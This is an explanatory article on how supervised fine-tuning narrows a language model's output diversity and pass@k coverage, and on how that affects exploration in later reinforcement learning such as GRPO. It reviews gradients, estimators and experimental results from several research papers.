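# Loss of output diversity in supervised fine-tuning and its effect on exploration in later reinforcement learning

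## How supervised fine-tuning sets what reinforcement learning can find

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer a question in a usable form. Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with written example answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the model's weights to make the demonstrations more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes the answers itself, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

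In mathematics, programming and puzzles, a program can score the model's output by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most experiments on the subject use it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT followed by RLVR as the dominant recipe for reasoning models. Training from human preferences, where a learned model of people's ratings supplies the reward, usually starts from an SFT model too. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is because reinforcement learning makes little progress from a poor starting point when the model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at every step.

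SFT trains the model on answers written by another source (off-policy), while RL trains it on answers sampled from its own policy (on-policy). The policy is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and each sampled response is a rollout. Because RL learns from these rollouts, it can only reinforce what the policy already produces at least occasionally. If SFT has concentrated the policy on one answer or one line of reasoning per prompt (diversity collapse), RL may have few distinct rollouts to choose between.

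### What the fine-tuning loss does to the alternatives

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration made of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model π assigns to each demonstrated token, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. The model computes those probabilities from logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss on the logits at one position has a very simple form:

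gradient = π − e,

where π is the vector of predicted probabilities and e is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 everywhere else. Training moves against the gradient. The demonstrated token's logit rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

The correction is largest where the model gave the demonstrated token the least probability. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that this treats two different situations alike. The model may be uncertain and the demonstration informative, or the model may already put most of its probability on a good alternative, with the demonstration differing only in wording.

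*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the demonstrated token. One training step changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. The logits of all three alternatives fall, and the most likely alternative's falls most, whether or not it is a sensible continuation. For example, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely after "I like".

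In principle, none of this narrows the model. Suppose that 70% of the people who write demonstrations for a certain kind of quadratic equation factor it and 30% use the formula. Averaged over their demonstrations, the gradient is π − p, where π is the model's distribution and p is the data's, and it is zero exactly when the model also factors 70% of the time. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces all the variety in the data. Minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) from the data to the model, which grows very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the data contain. Pretraining uses the same loss and produces models with varied outputs.

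An SFT set commonly holds one demonstration per prompt, so p is one-hot for that prompt and the gradient vanishes only when the demonstrated answer has probability 1. This may do little harm in a single pass over many similar prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them, cannot yet fit each one separately, and sees some demonstrations that factor and others that use the formula. By the third or fourth epoch (a full pass over the data), however, the model can recall which answer belongs to which prompt, and becoming more certain still lowers the loss. Li and colleagues stress that this process has no natural stopping point, so probability keeps moving to the demonstrated token until the alternatives have almost none. They regard cross-entropy as adequate for pretraining, where text is abundant, but unsuited to SFT, where it is scarce and the tasks allow many good answers.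 The model becomes overconfident, giving its favoured token more probability than the choices of the people who wrote the demonstrations would justify.

Some narrowing of outputs is still desirable. *SED-SFT* (2026) found that many token positions, such as those of fixed conjunctions and structural tokens, allow hardly any variation. Forcing variety at these positions may reduce accuracy.

The measured loss of variety can also be modest. Li and colleagues had the base model Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned with cross-entropy each write 32 responses to each of 100 general questions. The fine-tuned model scored 71.1 out of 100 for variety in wording, compared with 73.6 for the base model, and 13.9 for variety in meaning, compared with 14.2. The true fall may be larger, because the base model needed five worked examples in its prompt to answer at all, and these probably made its responses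 less varied. These scores describe only the surface of chat responses and don't measure whether a model still occasionally reaches the right answer to a hard problem.

### Pass@k and policy entropy

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k to evaluate Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. Researchers use pass@k at large k to estimate a model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least sometimes.

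If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Nobody knows pᵢ exactly, though. Chen and colleagues drew n samples per problem (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n contain no correct one. It is tempting to estimate pᵢ as c/n and put that into the first formula, but the result is biased, and the bias is downward. With 1 correct sample out of 10, the shortcut gives a pass@5 of 41%, while the unbiased estimator gives 50%. The estimator needs independent samples and an n that is reasonably large relative to k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes.

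Pass@k measures only whether any of k samples is correct, so a model that solves a problem one way scores the same as a model that solves it five ways. It also mixes accuracy with variety, since anything that raises pᵢ raises pass@k. When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess counts as a success, and lucky guesses affect the score more as k grows. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison at one fixed temperature can favour one model for reasons unrelated to its training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a more direct measure of variety, the number of different final answers among k samples, which also works on problems the model never solves.

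The other common measurement is policy entropy. At one position in a response the entropy is

H = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

summed over all tokens a in the vocabulary, and policy entropy is the average of H over the positions in the model's own rollouts. For the four-token distribution above, H is 1.28 (with natural logarithms). If training moves the probabilities to 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01, H drops to 0.17. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, call entropy a critical metric for output diversity, and it has the practical advantage that a training run produces it at almost no extra cost.

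Token entropy measures variation in token choice, but many token choices in a long solution hardly matter. If a model picks between two approaches with equal probability at one position in a 500-token solution and is certain everywhere else, its average entropy is about 0.001. That looks like total collapse, even though the model still uses two approaches. A model that always follows one approach but varies its synonyms has far higher entropy. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an entropy bonus during SFT raised token entropy without improving pass@32.

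### Why a uniform group gives no gradient

The RL method in most of these experiments is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network of comparable size to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each response against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts, scores them, and gives each one an advantage:

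advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, with limits on how far a single batch can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO as the same kind of update with different weights. Both follow the gradient of the log-probability of some text, but SFT gives every demonstration a weight of 1, while GRPO weights each of the model's own samples by how its reward compares with those of other samples for the same prompt.

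*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the advantage of a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts in its group. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.38. A rare correct rollout therefore has a large effect once it is sampled.

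GRPO can reinforce a correct solution only if the model samples one. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that the model almost never solves within a group. On the paper's hard problem set, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. When every advantage is zero, the only remaining training signal in the original form of GRPO is a KL penalty that pulls the policy back towards a reference model. In *DeepSeekMath* that reference is initially the SFT model, so the penalty doesn't move the policy towards new solutions.

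If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers is mixed, containing both correct and incorrect ones, with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. The table gives this probability for groups of 8 and for groups of 64, the size used in the original experiments.

| Chance of solving the problem in one try | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
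| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger groups help with problems that the model rarely solves, but they require more computation and don't help with problems that it never solves. Uniform groups are common in real runs. In the setup of *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40% of the rollouts in a training batch had zero advantage, and they diluted the gradient from the rest because the loss averages over the whole batch. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, avoids this dilution by discarding uniform groups and sampling more prompts until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the discarded problems are likely to be the hard ones.

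*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems whose sampled answers were all wrong and a model's relative test performance over the course of training. Such problems provide no gradient, but the correlation does not show how much this hurts performance, because a weaker model would have more of them and also score lower on tests.

### Two models with the same accuracy

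Two hypothetical fine-tuned models are about to start RL on the same problem set. Model A solves each problem with probability 0.5, while Model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| Groups of 8 with mixed results | 99.2% | 0% |

Models A and B score the same on an accuracy test, but they differ sharply in what they can learn from GRPO. Nearly every prompt gives model A both a correct rollout to reinforce and a wrong one to suppress. Model B gets no gradient from the reward on any prompt, so it also can't learn something on one problem that would help it with another. Real models fall between these extremes, usually with a long tail of problems that they solve once in hundreds or thousands of tries.

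The example is about chances of success, which are related to diversity but not the same. Model B might give eight different wrong answers to each problem it fails, with high entropy throughout, and its groups would still be uniform. Conversely, suppose SFT teaches a model a new method and raises its chance of solving some problem from 0.1% to 30%. The share of mixed groups of eight rises from 0.8% to 94%, even if every response now follows the same method and entropy has fallen. SFT can prevent exploration or make it possible, and which effect dominates depends on the model, the demonstrations and the problems.

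The worry that SFT limits exploration therefore combines three separate claims, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for all three.

- **SFT narrows outputs.** Testing this takes only a comparison of the same model before and after SFT, on pass@k at large k or on the number of distinct answers.
- **A narrow start limits reinforcement learning.** Here researchers have to run the RL stage itself from several starting points and compare where the runs end. A low pass@k before RL is a reason to expect a poor result, but it is not the result.
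- **Lost diversity is the cause, and not some other effect of SFT.** This is the hardest to establish, because SFT changes many things at once. Kang and colleagues found that models overtrained in SFT gained less from RL, but the same models also showed rising loss on held-out examples, the usual sign of overfitting. In the experiments of 2024 by Li and colleagues, the training method that preserved more diversity also preserved more of the model's earlier knowledge, so forgetting is another candidate. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change diversity on purpose while it holds accuracy and knowledge roughly fixed.

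## Grade-school maths: more correct first answers, fewer problems solved in many tries

Early support for the claim that SFT narrows a model's outputs came from an effort to train a verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. With a verifier, a system could write 100 solutions to a problem and submit the one with the highest score. This only helps if at least one of the 100 is correct.

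Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems for 100 epochs. The share of test problems it solved with a single try rose almost throughout, but the share it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attributed the fall to overconfidence from repeated passes over the same solutions, which only becomes noticeable when the model gets several tries. They therefore stopped after two epochs when training the model that wrote solutions for the verifier, although its single-try accuracy would have kept improving.

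They described the fall as a collapse in the diversity of solutions, but the plot they cited shows only solve rates, and they didn't count distinct solutions. They also sampled the 100 tries at a temperature of 0.7. A model that trains for longer has a sharper distribution, so sampling the later checkpoints at a higher temperature might have made the fall smaller.

### Overconfidence, with and without written reasoning

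Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built Codex, found the same pattern in a newer model on harder problems in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and tested it on another 500. In the main experiment, the model learned to give the final answer without any working. In a second experiment, it learned from worked solutions.

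| Training data | Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | – | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Answers only | 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | – | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Worked solutions | 1 | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% | – | – |
| Worked solutions | 3 | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% | – | – |
| Worked solutions | 5 | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% | – | – |

Three more epochs of training on answers only raised the model's score with one try but lowered its score with 4,000 tries by about 20 points. The score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 fell almost as much, from 84.2% to 65.9%.

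Some of this lost coverage was probably guesswork. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition, pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random would find the right one within 4,000 tries about 98% of the time. After one epoch, the model was right on a single try 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random picks. It was mostly guessing across a wide range of numbers, and further training narrowed that range. Many answers in MATH are also small whole numbers, so wide guessing helps there too.

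The results with worked solutions are quite different, and they are closer to RLVR, where rollouts normally contain written reasoning. Coverage at 64 tries rose by ten points between the first and third epochs, then fell by less than one point, which is about the size of the measurement error. Chen and colleagues found that the model's confidence also rose less in this setting, as their account predicts. They didn't test beyond 64 tries, so coverage could still fall at several thousand.

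On a single problem, anything that raises the chance of success in one try also raises the chance of at least one success in many, so pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls only when they are averaged over several problems. Suppose that a model ranks two candidate answers to each problem, and that its first choice is right on 80% of problems and its second choice on the other 20%, but it can't tell which problems are which. To maximise pass@1, it should always give its first choice. To maximise pass@2, it should give its first choice 80% of the time, and to maximise pass@8, only about 55% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove general bounds on how confident the model should be, which fall as the number of samples grows. Cross-entropy training works against this, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the demonstrated answer.

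To check this, they measured the probability that the model gave to its greedy answer, the one built by taking the most likely token at every step. On the test problems this probability rose over the epochs, and by the end only a small part of the answers with high probability were correct. Easy training problems contributed most to the damage. Chen and colleagues took unseen training problems at each difficulty level and calculated whether a training step on them would improve pass@256 on the test set. Early in the first epoch, problems at every level would improve it. Near the end of that epoch, problems at the two easiest levels no longer would, and those at the easiest level would lower it.

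Their remedy is a loss called Direct Coverage Optimization. If the model gives the demonstrated answer probability p, the ordinary loss is −log p, and the new one is

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ),

the negative log-probability that the answer turns up at least once in N samples. The gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ).

F is close to 1 when p is tiny and drops quickly once p passes 1/N. For N = 256, F is 0.58 at p = 0.4%, 0.21 at p = 1% and 0.03 at p = 2%. Training on an example therefore practically stops once the model assigns that example's answer a probability of a few per cent.

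On MATH with answers only, the loss worked as designed, and a model trained for a particular N did best when the number of tries was close to N. No single N was best for every number of tries. With worked solutions and N = 64, pass@64 after five epochs was 64.3% instead of 60.9%, but pass@1 was 7.8% instead of 9.9%. Because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, this version of the loss also requires sampling solutions to estimate p. Chen and colleagues estimate that drawing 64 samples per example takes about ten times as much computation as the training step itself.

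They also tried it on formal theorem proving, where software checks every step of a proof and a model can make use of thousands of attempts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on proofs in the language Lean and limited its confidence in each proof step separately. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the cross-entropy model had a success rate of 37.4% on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems. The best of four settings raised this to 39.5%, and two of the four brought no gain. Pooling the attempts of five models with different confidence limits (one of them the cross-entropy model) raised it to 43.6%, compared with 39.5% for the cross-entropy model with the same total number of attempts. Much of that gain may come from pooling five different models, whatever their confidence limits. A pool of five cross-entropy models trained with different random seeds would have separated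 the effect of pooling from that of the limits.

These experiments show that longer training with cross-entropy can reduce coverage, and that lower confidence preserves some of it. None of them includes a reinforcement-learning stage.

### Ten epochs on rephrased problems

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured diversity directly and then ran reinforcement learning from different SFT checkpoints. Most of their experiments use two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned these for ten epochs on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a dataset of rephrased GSM8K and MATH training problems with worked solutions. They then tested the models on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems, sampling 100 reasoning traces (complete solutions with intermediate steps) for each problem.

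Pass@1 kept improving with longer SFT, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. Dang and colleagues estimated pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the observed success rate. This estimate is biased downwards except on problems that a model always or never solves. Later checkpoints have more of those problems, so the estimate understates pass@k most for early checkpoints. The true fall in pass@32 should therefore be slightly larger than measured.

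They measured diversity among the 100 traces for each GSM8K problem in three ways:

- **Answers:** the number of different final answers, divided by the number of traces.
- **Operations:** the number of different sequences of arithmetic operations, divided by the number of traces. In GSM8K each step is a simple calculation such as 5 + 3 = 8, so a program can extract the sequence.
- **Meaning:** how similar the traces are on average, according to a separate model that turns each text into a vector.

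All three kinds of diversity fell steadily as Gemma's SFT continued. By the end, the model put most of its probability on one answer and one way of reaching it. Models that have gone through a complete modern training pipeline show similarly little diversity on GSM8K. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), 16 samples for a problem amounted to about 1.3 responses with distinct meanings.

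Part of the fall in these measures follows from better accuracy. A model that gets 50 of 100 answers to a problem right can give at most 51 different answers, while one that gets 90 right can give at most 11. A model that has become reliable on a problem will also tend to repeat the same calculation. Low diversity is more worrying on problems where the model keeps repeating a wrong answer, but the average over all problems mixes these with problems it has learned to solve.

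Most of the missing answers were still in the model. At Qwen's last SFT checkpoint, four ordinary samples included the right answer for 64.8% of problems. Its four most probable distinct answers included it for 81.4%, close to the highest figure at any checkpoint, 83.2%. Sampling repeatedly produced the most probable answer and rarely the less likely ones, which matters almost as much for GRPO as losing those answers entirely.

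These comparisons, like those by Cobbe and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, are between earlier and later stages of SFT, and the earliest checkpoint had already trained for an epoch. They are good evidence that too much SFT narrows a model, but they don't show whether a short SFT stage reduces coverage below the base model's.

### The mean and variance of the error rate

Dang and colleagues relate the fall in pass@k to the way errors are spread over problems. Let e be the model's error rate on one problem, that is, the chance that a sampled solution is wrong. Its pass@k on that problem is 1 − eᵏ, and the benchmark score is

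pass@k = 1 − average of eᵏ.

We can write eᵏ as e² raised to the power k/2. For k of 2 or more this power is a convex function, which curves upwards, and for such functions Jensen's inequality states that the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The average of eᵏ is therefore at least (average of e²) raised to the power k/2. The average of a square is always the square of the mean plus the variance, so

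pass@k ≤ 1 − (mean² + variance)^(k/2),

where the mean and variance are those of the error rate across problems. The ceiling on pass@k falls if the average error rises, and it also falls if the average stays the same while the errors become more uneven.

Models A and B from the earlier example have the same average error. Model A gets half its samples wrong on every problem, so the variance of its error rate across problems is 0. Model B gets every sample right on half the problems and every sample wrong on the rest.

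| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the error | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bound on pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| True pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.50 |

The bound is exact for model A but very loose for model B, whose pass@k never exceeds 0.50 however many samples it draws, while its bound approaches 1. At k = 2 the bound is exact for every model, because the power is then 1 and Jensen's inequality becomes an equality. For larger k, the mean and variance of the error rate don't determine pass@k. For example, one model might have error rates of 0.25 on half the problems and 0.75 on the rest. Another might always solve an eighth of the problems, never solve another eighth, and have an error rate of 0.5 on the remaining three quarters. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625, but the first has a pass@8 of 95% and the second 87%.

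For Gemma on GSM8K, the average error rate fell during SFT, but the error rates on individual problems moved towards 0 and 1, so their variance rose. Dang and colleagues regard this as the direct explanation for the fall in pass@k. The effect on pass@2 can be calculated exactly. If the mean error rate falls from 0.6 to 0.5, its square falls by 0.11, so pass@2 gets worse only if the variance rises by more than 0.11. For pass@32, a lower ceiling on the score makes a fall plausible but does not prove it.

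Higher variance does not always mean lower diversity. A model that commits to one answer per problem will be nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each, which raises the variance. But a model that masters the easy problems and makes no progress on the hard ones also has a higher variance, even if its answers to the hard ones stay as varied as before. The separate diversity measurements make the first explanation more likely here.

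The effect also occurs outside language models. Dang and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs to separate two classes. Once it had separated the training examples, further training kept increasing its weights, which pushed its predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. Its pass@1 on test examples improved while its pass@k fell.

### Several equally good strategies

Reinforcement learning might bring back a model's other strategies after SFT has left it relying mainly on one. Dang and colleagues studied this mathematically in a bandit, a standard simplified problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In their version, K good arms give a reward of 1 and one bad arm gives 0. The good arms represent different correct ways to solve the same problem. They give the policy one logit per arm and train it with either a simplified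 GRPO or REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that makes each sampled choice more probable in proportion to its reward.

Without a KL penalty, the policy ends up on a single good arm. The theorem says this happens with probability 1 for both methods, provided that the step size is small enough and training continues forever. A single GRPO update shows why. Suppose that, in a group of eight samples, five choose the first good arm, two choose the second, and one chooses the bad arm. Every good choice has the same advantage, 0.38, but it is added five times for the first arm and only twice for the second, so the first arm's logit rises two and a half times as much. The first arm is then likely to appear even more often in the next group. The reward is the same for every good arm, but a small lead tends to grow, and even arms that start out equal get a lead by chance sooner or later.

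A KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point prevents this collapse. When training with the penalty settles, the probability of each arm is proportional to

p₀(i) · exp(rᵢ / β),

where p₀(i) is the arm's starting probability, rᵢ its reward and β the strength of the penalty. All good arms have the same reward, so all of them are multiplied by the same number and their proportions stay as they were. If two good arms start at 60% and 10%, with 30% on the bad arm, the ratio between the good ones is still six to one at the end. The proof covers REINFORCE only and assumes that training does settle. In this setting the penalty can preserve the variety that SFT left, but it can't restore any that SFT removed.

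Unlike the bandit, a real language model writes thousands of tokens and uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem changes its behaviour on others. Its strategies are also rarely equally good. The first theorem doesn't bound how long the collapse takes. GRPO skips every group whose answers are all correct, so updates become rarer as the bad arm's probability falls, and the collapse could take far longer than any real training run.

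More importantly, a narrow start doesn't lower the final reward in this bandit. As long as at least one good arm has some probability, training without the penalty pushes the bad arm's probability towards zero and the policy's reward towards the maximum, whether the policy began with one likely strategy or ten. Dang and colleagues conclude that a diverse start is critical for reinforcement learning to generalise, but they prove only that the training won't restore lost variety. Showing that this loss lowers accuracy requires problems where the most likely strategy fails and the alternatives have become too rare to sample.

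Their experiments are limited but agree with the theorems. When they trained Qwen further on GSM8K with PPO, GRPO's predecessor, starting from several SFT checkpoints, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k could fall further. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, an earlier workshop version of this work, made the stronger claim that pass@k "fails to recover" with reinforcement learning.

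### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

The obvious remedy is to stop SFT early, but the early checkpoint has lower accuracy. Dang and colleagues instead combined two checkpoints with a technique called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of two models number by number:

w = ½ · w(early) + ½ · w(late).

Other researchers introduced the method in 2022 to make fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data. They averaged the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the pretrained model. Dang and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with the SFT checkpoint after one epoch. The result is a single model of the same size, which takes no more compute to run and needs no further training.

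Over a range of mixing proportions, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Equal weights worked well on all the paper's datasets, so the paper uses that setting. With equal weights, pass@1 and pass@k both kept improving as the late checkpoint received more SFT, even after the unaveraged model's pass@k had started to fall. On the MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model also did 5 to 7% better than its last SFT checkpoint when a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose the final answer from many attempts.

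Raising the sampling temperature also makes outputs more varied, and it doesn't require a second checkpoint. Dang and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.6 on Gemma. Higher settings improved pass@k but didn't reach that of the final averaged model at any point in SFT. The distribution of errors helps explain why. At a temperature of 1.5, the variance of the last checkpoint's error rates fell, but their mean rose. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so raising it makes the model more likely to try a different method but also more likely to write 7 instead of 8 in a sum. Adding a rule that excludes very unlikely tokens didn't solve the problem. Averaging the weights lowered both the mean error and the variance, although the paper gives no theory of why.

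Dang and colleagues then ran GRPO from three starting points: the last SFT checkpoint, an earlier one with the highest pass@4, and the averaged model. They used Gemma on GSM8K and Qwen on MATH, with another 30,000 rephrased problems and a reward for a correct final answer. Training from the last checkpoint improved pass@1 slowly. Training from the early checkpoint worked better, and the averaged model reached a higher pass@1 than either, with less training data.

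These runs bear on the second claim, that starting from a model with less diverse outputs limits reinforcement learning. The averaged model's success is the weaker evidence, because it began with both higher accuracy and higher coverage, and either could have helped. The comparison between the early and late checkpoints is more informative. The early checkpoint began with lower accuracy but responded better to GRPO, which is hard to explain if accuracy alone determines what a model can learn. But it had also overfit less and may have kept more of its earlier knowledge, so the runs don't isolate diversity as the cause. They also cover only two models of at most 2 billion parameters, each on one benchmark.

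The pattern was weaker in a larger model with broader data. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a dataset of mathematics, science and programming questions with long reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. On AIME 2024, with 40 samples per problem, the number of different answers fell during SFT, but pass@k did not. Pass@1 grew at a constant rate, while the growth of pass@16 and pass@32 slowed early. Averaging the last checkpoint with the one from the third epoch still improved both pass@1 and pass@k. The model was learning to solve new problems, and this apparently outweighed the loss from repeating itself.

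### Released models compared with their starting points

The same month, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reported no consistent sign of diversity collapse in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Their paper is mainly about unreliable evaluation, and they retested many published reasoning models under identical conditions. To check for diversity collapse, they compared four models with the models their developers had started from.

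Three of the four models, Open-RS3, DeepScaleR and II-Thought, come from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The fourth, S1.1-7B, comes from SFT of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such traces. Each table cell gives the percentage-point change in pass@1, then in pass@10.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
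|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | RL | +1.5 / +1.5 | −1.0 / +1.4 | −0.9 / +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | RL | +9.0 / +0.2 | +4.4 / +2.2 | +6.1 / −1.7 |
| II-Thought | RL | +2.5 / −3.6 | +0.8 / +1.2 | +6.3 / +0.2 |
| S1.1-7B | SFT | +5.7 / +13.5 | +11.9 / +10.4 | +5.8 / +9.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too, which would count against diversity collapse. II-Thought on AIME 2024 and DeepScaleR on AMC 2023 both gained in pass@1 and lost in pass@10, the pattern that Dang and colleagues describe. DeepScaleR's gains also shrink on every test as the number of tries grows. But these tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so a single problem shifts a score by about 3 points, and most of the losses are no larger than that. The data are too noisy to confirm or rule out a collapse from reinforcement learning.

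The results for the three RL models can't show how SFT affected coverage. The comparison begins after SFT, so any coverage that SFT removed is missing from both sides.

S1.1-7B is the one relevant case, and it is clear evidence against the idea that SFT must reduce coverage. Its pass@10 rose by about 10 points or more on all three tests, and on two of them it rose by more than pass@1. But Cobbe, Chen, Dang and their colleagues made a different comparison, following models through repeated passes over the same data. Fine-tuning S1.1-7B changed the kind of reasoning it could produce, and long traces from a much stronger model may have taught it to solve problems that were previously out of its reach. Its coverage could also have peaked before the last epoch and still ended higher than it started, which Hochlehnert and colleagues could not check because they had no intermediate checkpoints.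 They also started from an instruction-tuned model, which had presumably lost some variety already, so the result doesn't show how SFT would have changed the base model's coverage.

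## Reinforcement learning from a base model and from fine-tuned checkpoints

To measure how much SFT limits later reinforcement learning, researchers can run the same reinforcement learning from a base model and from fine-tuned versions of it, then compare the final performance. *DeepSeek-R1* had shown that reinforcement learning can start from a base model without any SFT, an approach called zero RL. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero RL to ten open base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all ten improved at mathematics. They also tested the effect of adding an SFT stage before reinforcement learning on one of these models, Mistral-Small-24B.

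Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 15,000 worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. These solutions were short and conventional, unlike the long reasoning traces that many developers now use as a cold start. The researchers saved the model after 100 and 500 steps of SFT, where a step is one update of the weights on a batch of examples, and then ran GRPO from both checkpoints and from the base model. The model wrote eight rollouts per problem, and each earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

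The fine-tuned checkpoints started well ahead of the base model, but after reinforcement learning the base model had a higher average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and wrote longer responses. The checkpoint with 500 steps of SFT ended with lower accuracy than the one with 100 steps. Zeng and colleagues plot these results but give exact scores only for the base model, whose average rose from 27.6% to 49.6%.

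GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled each response to an olympiad problem by whether it split the problem into subgoals, enumerated cases, verified its results or backtracked from an error. In the run from the base model, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. In the run that started after 100 steps of SFT, enumeration, verification and backtracking all peaked at lower levels than in the run from the base model. In the run that started after 500 steps, enumeration and verification declined late in the reinforcement learning.

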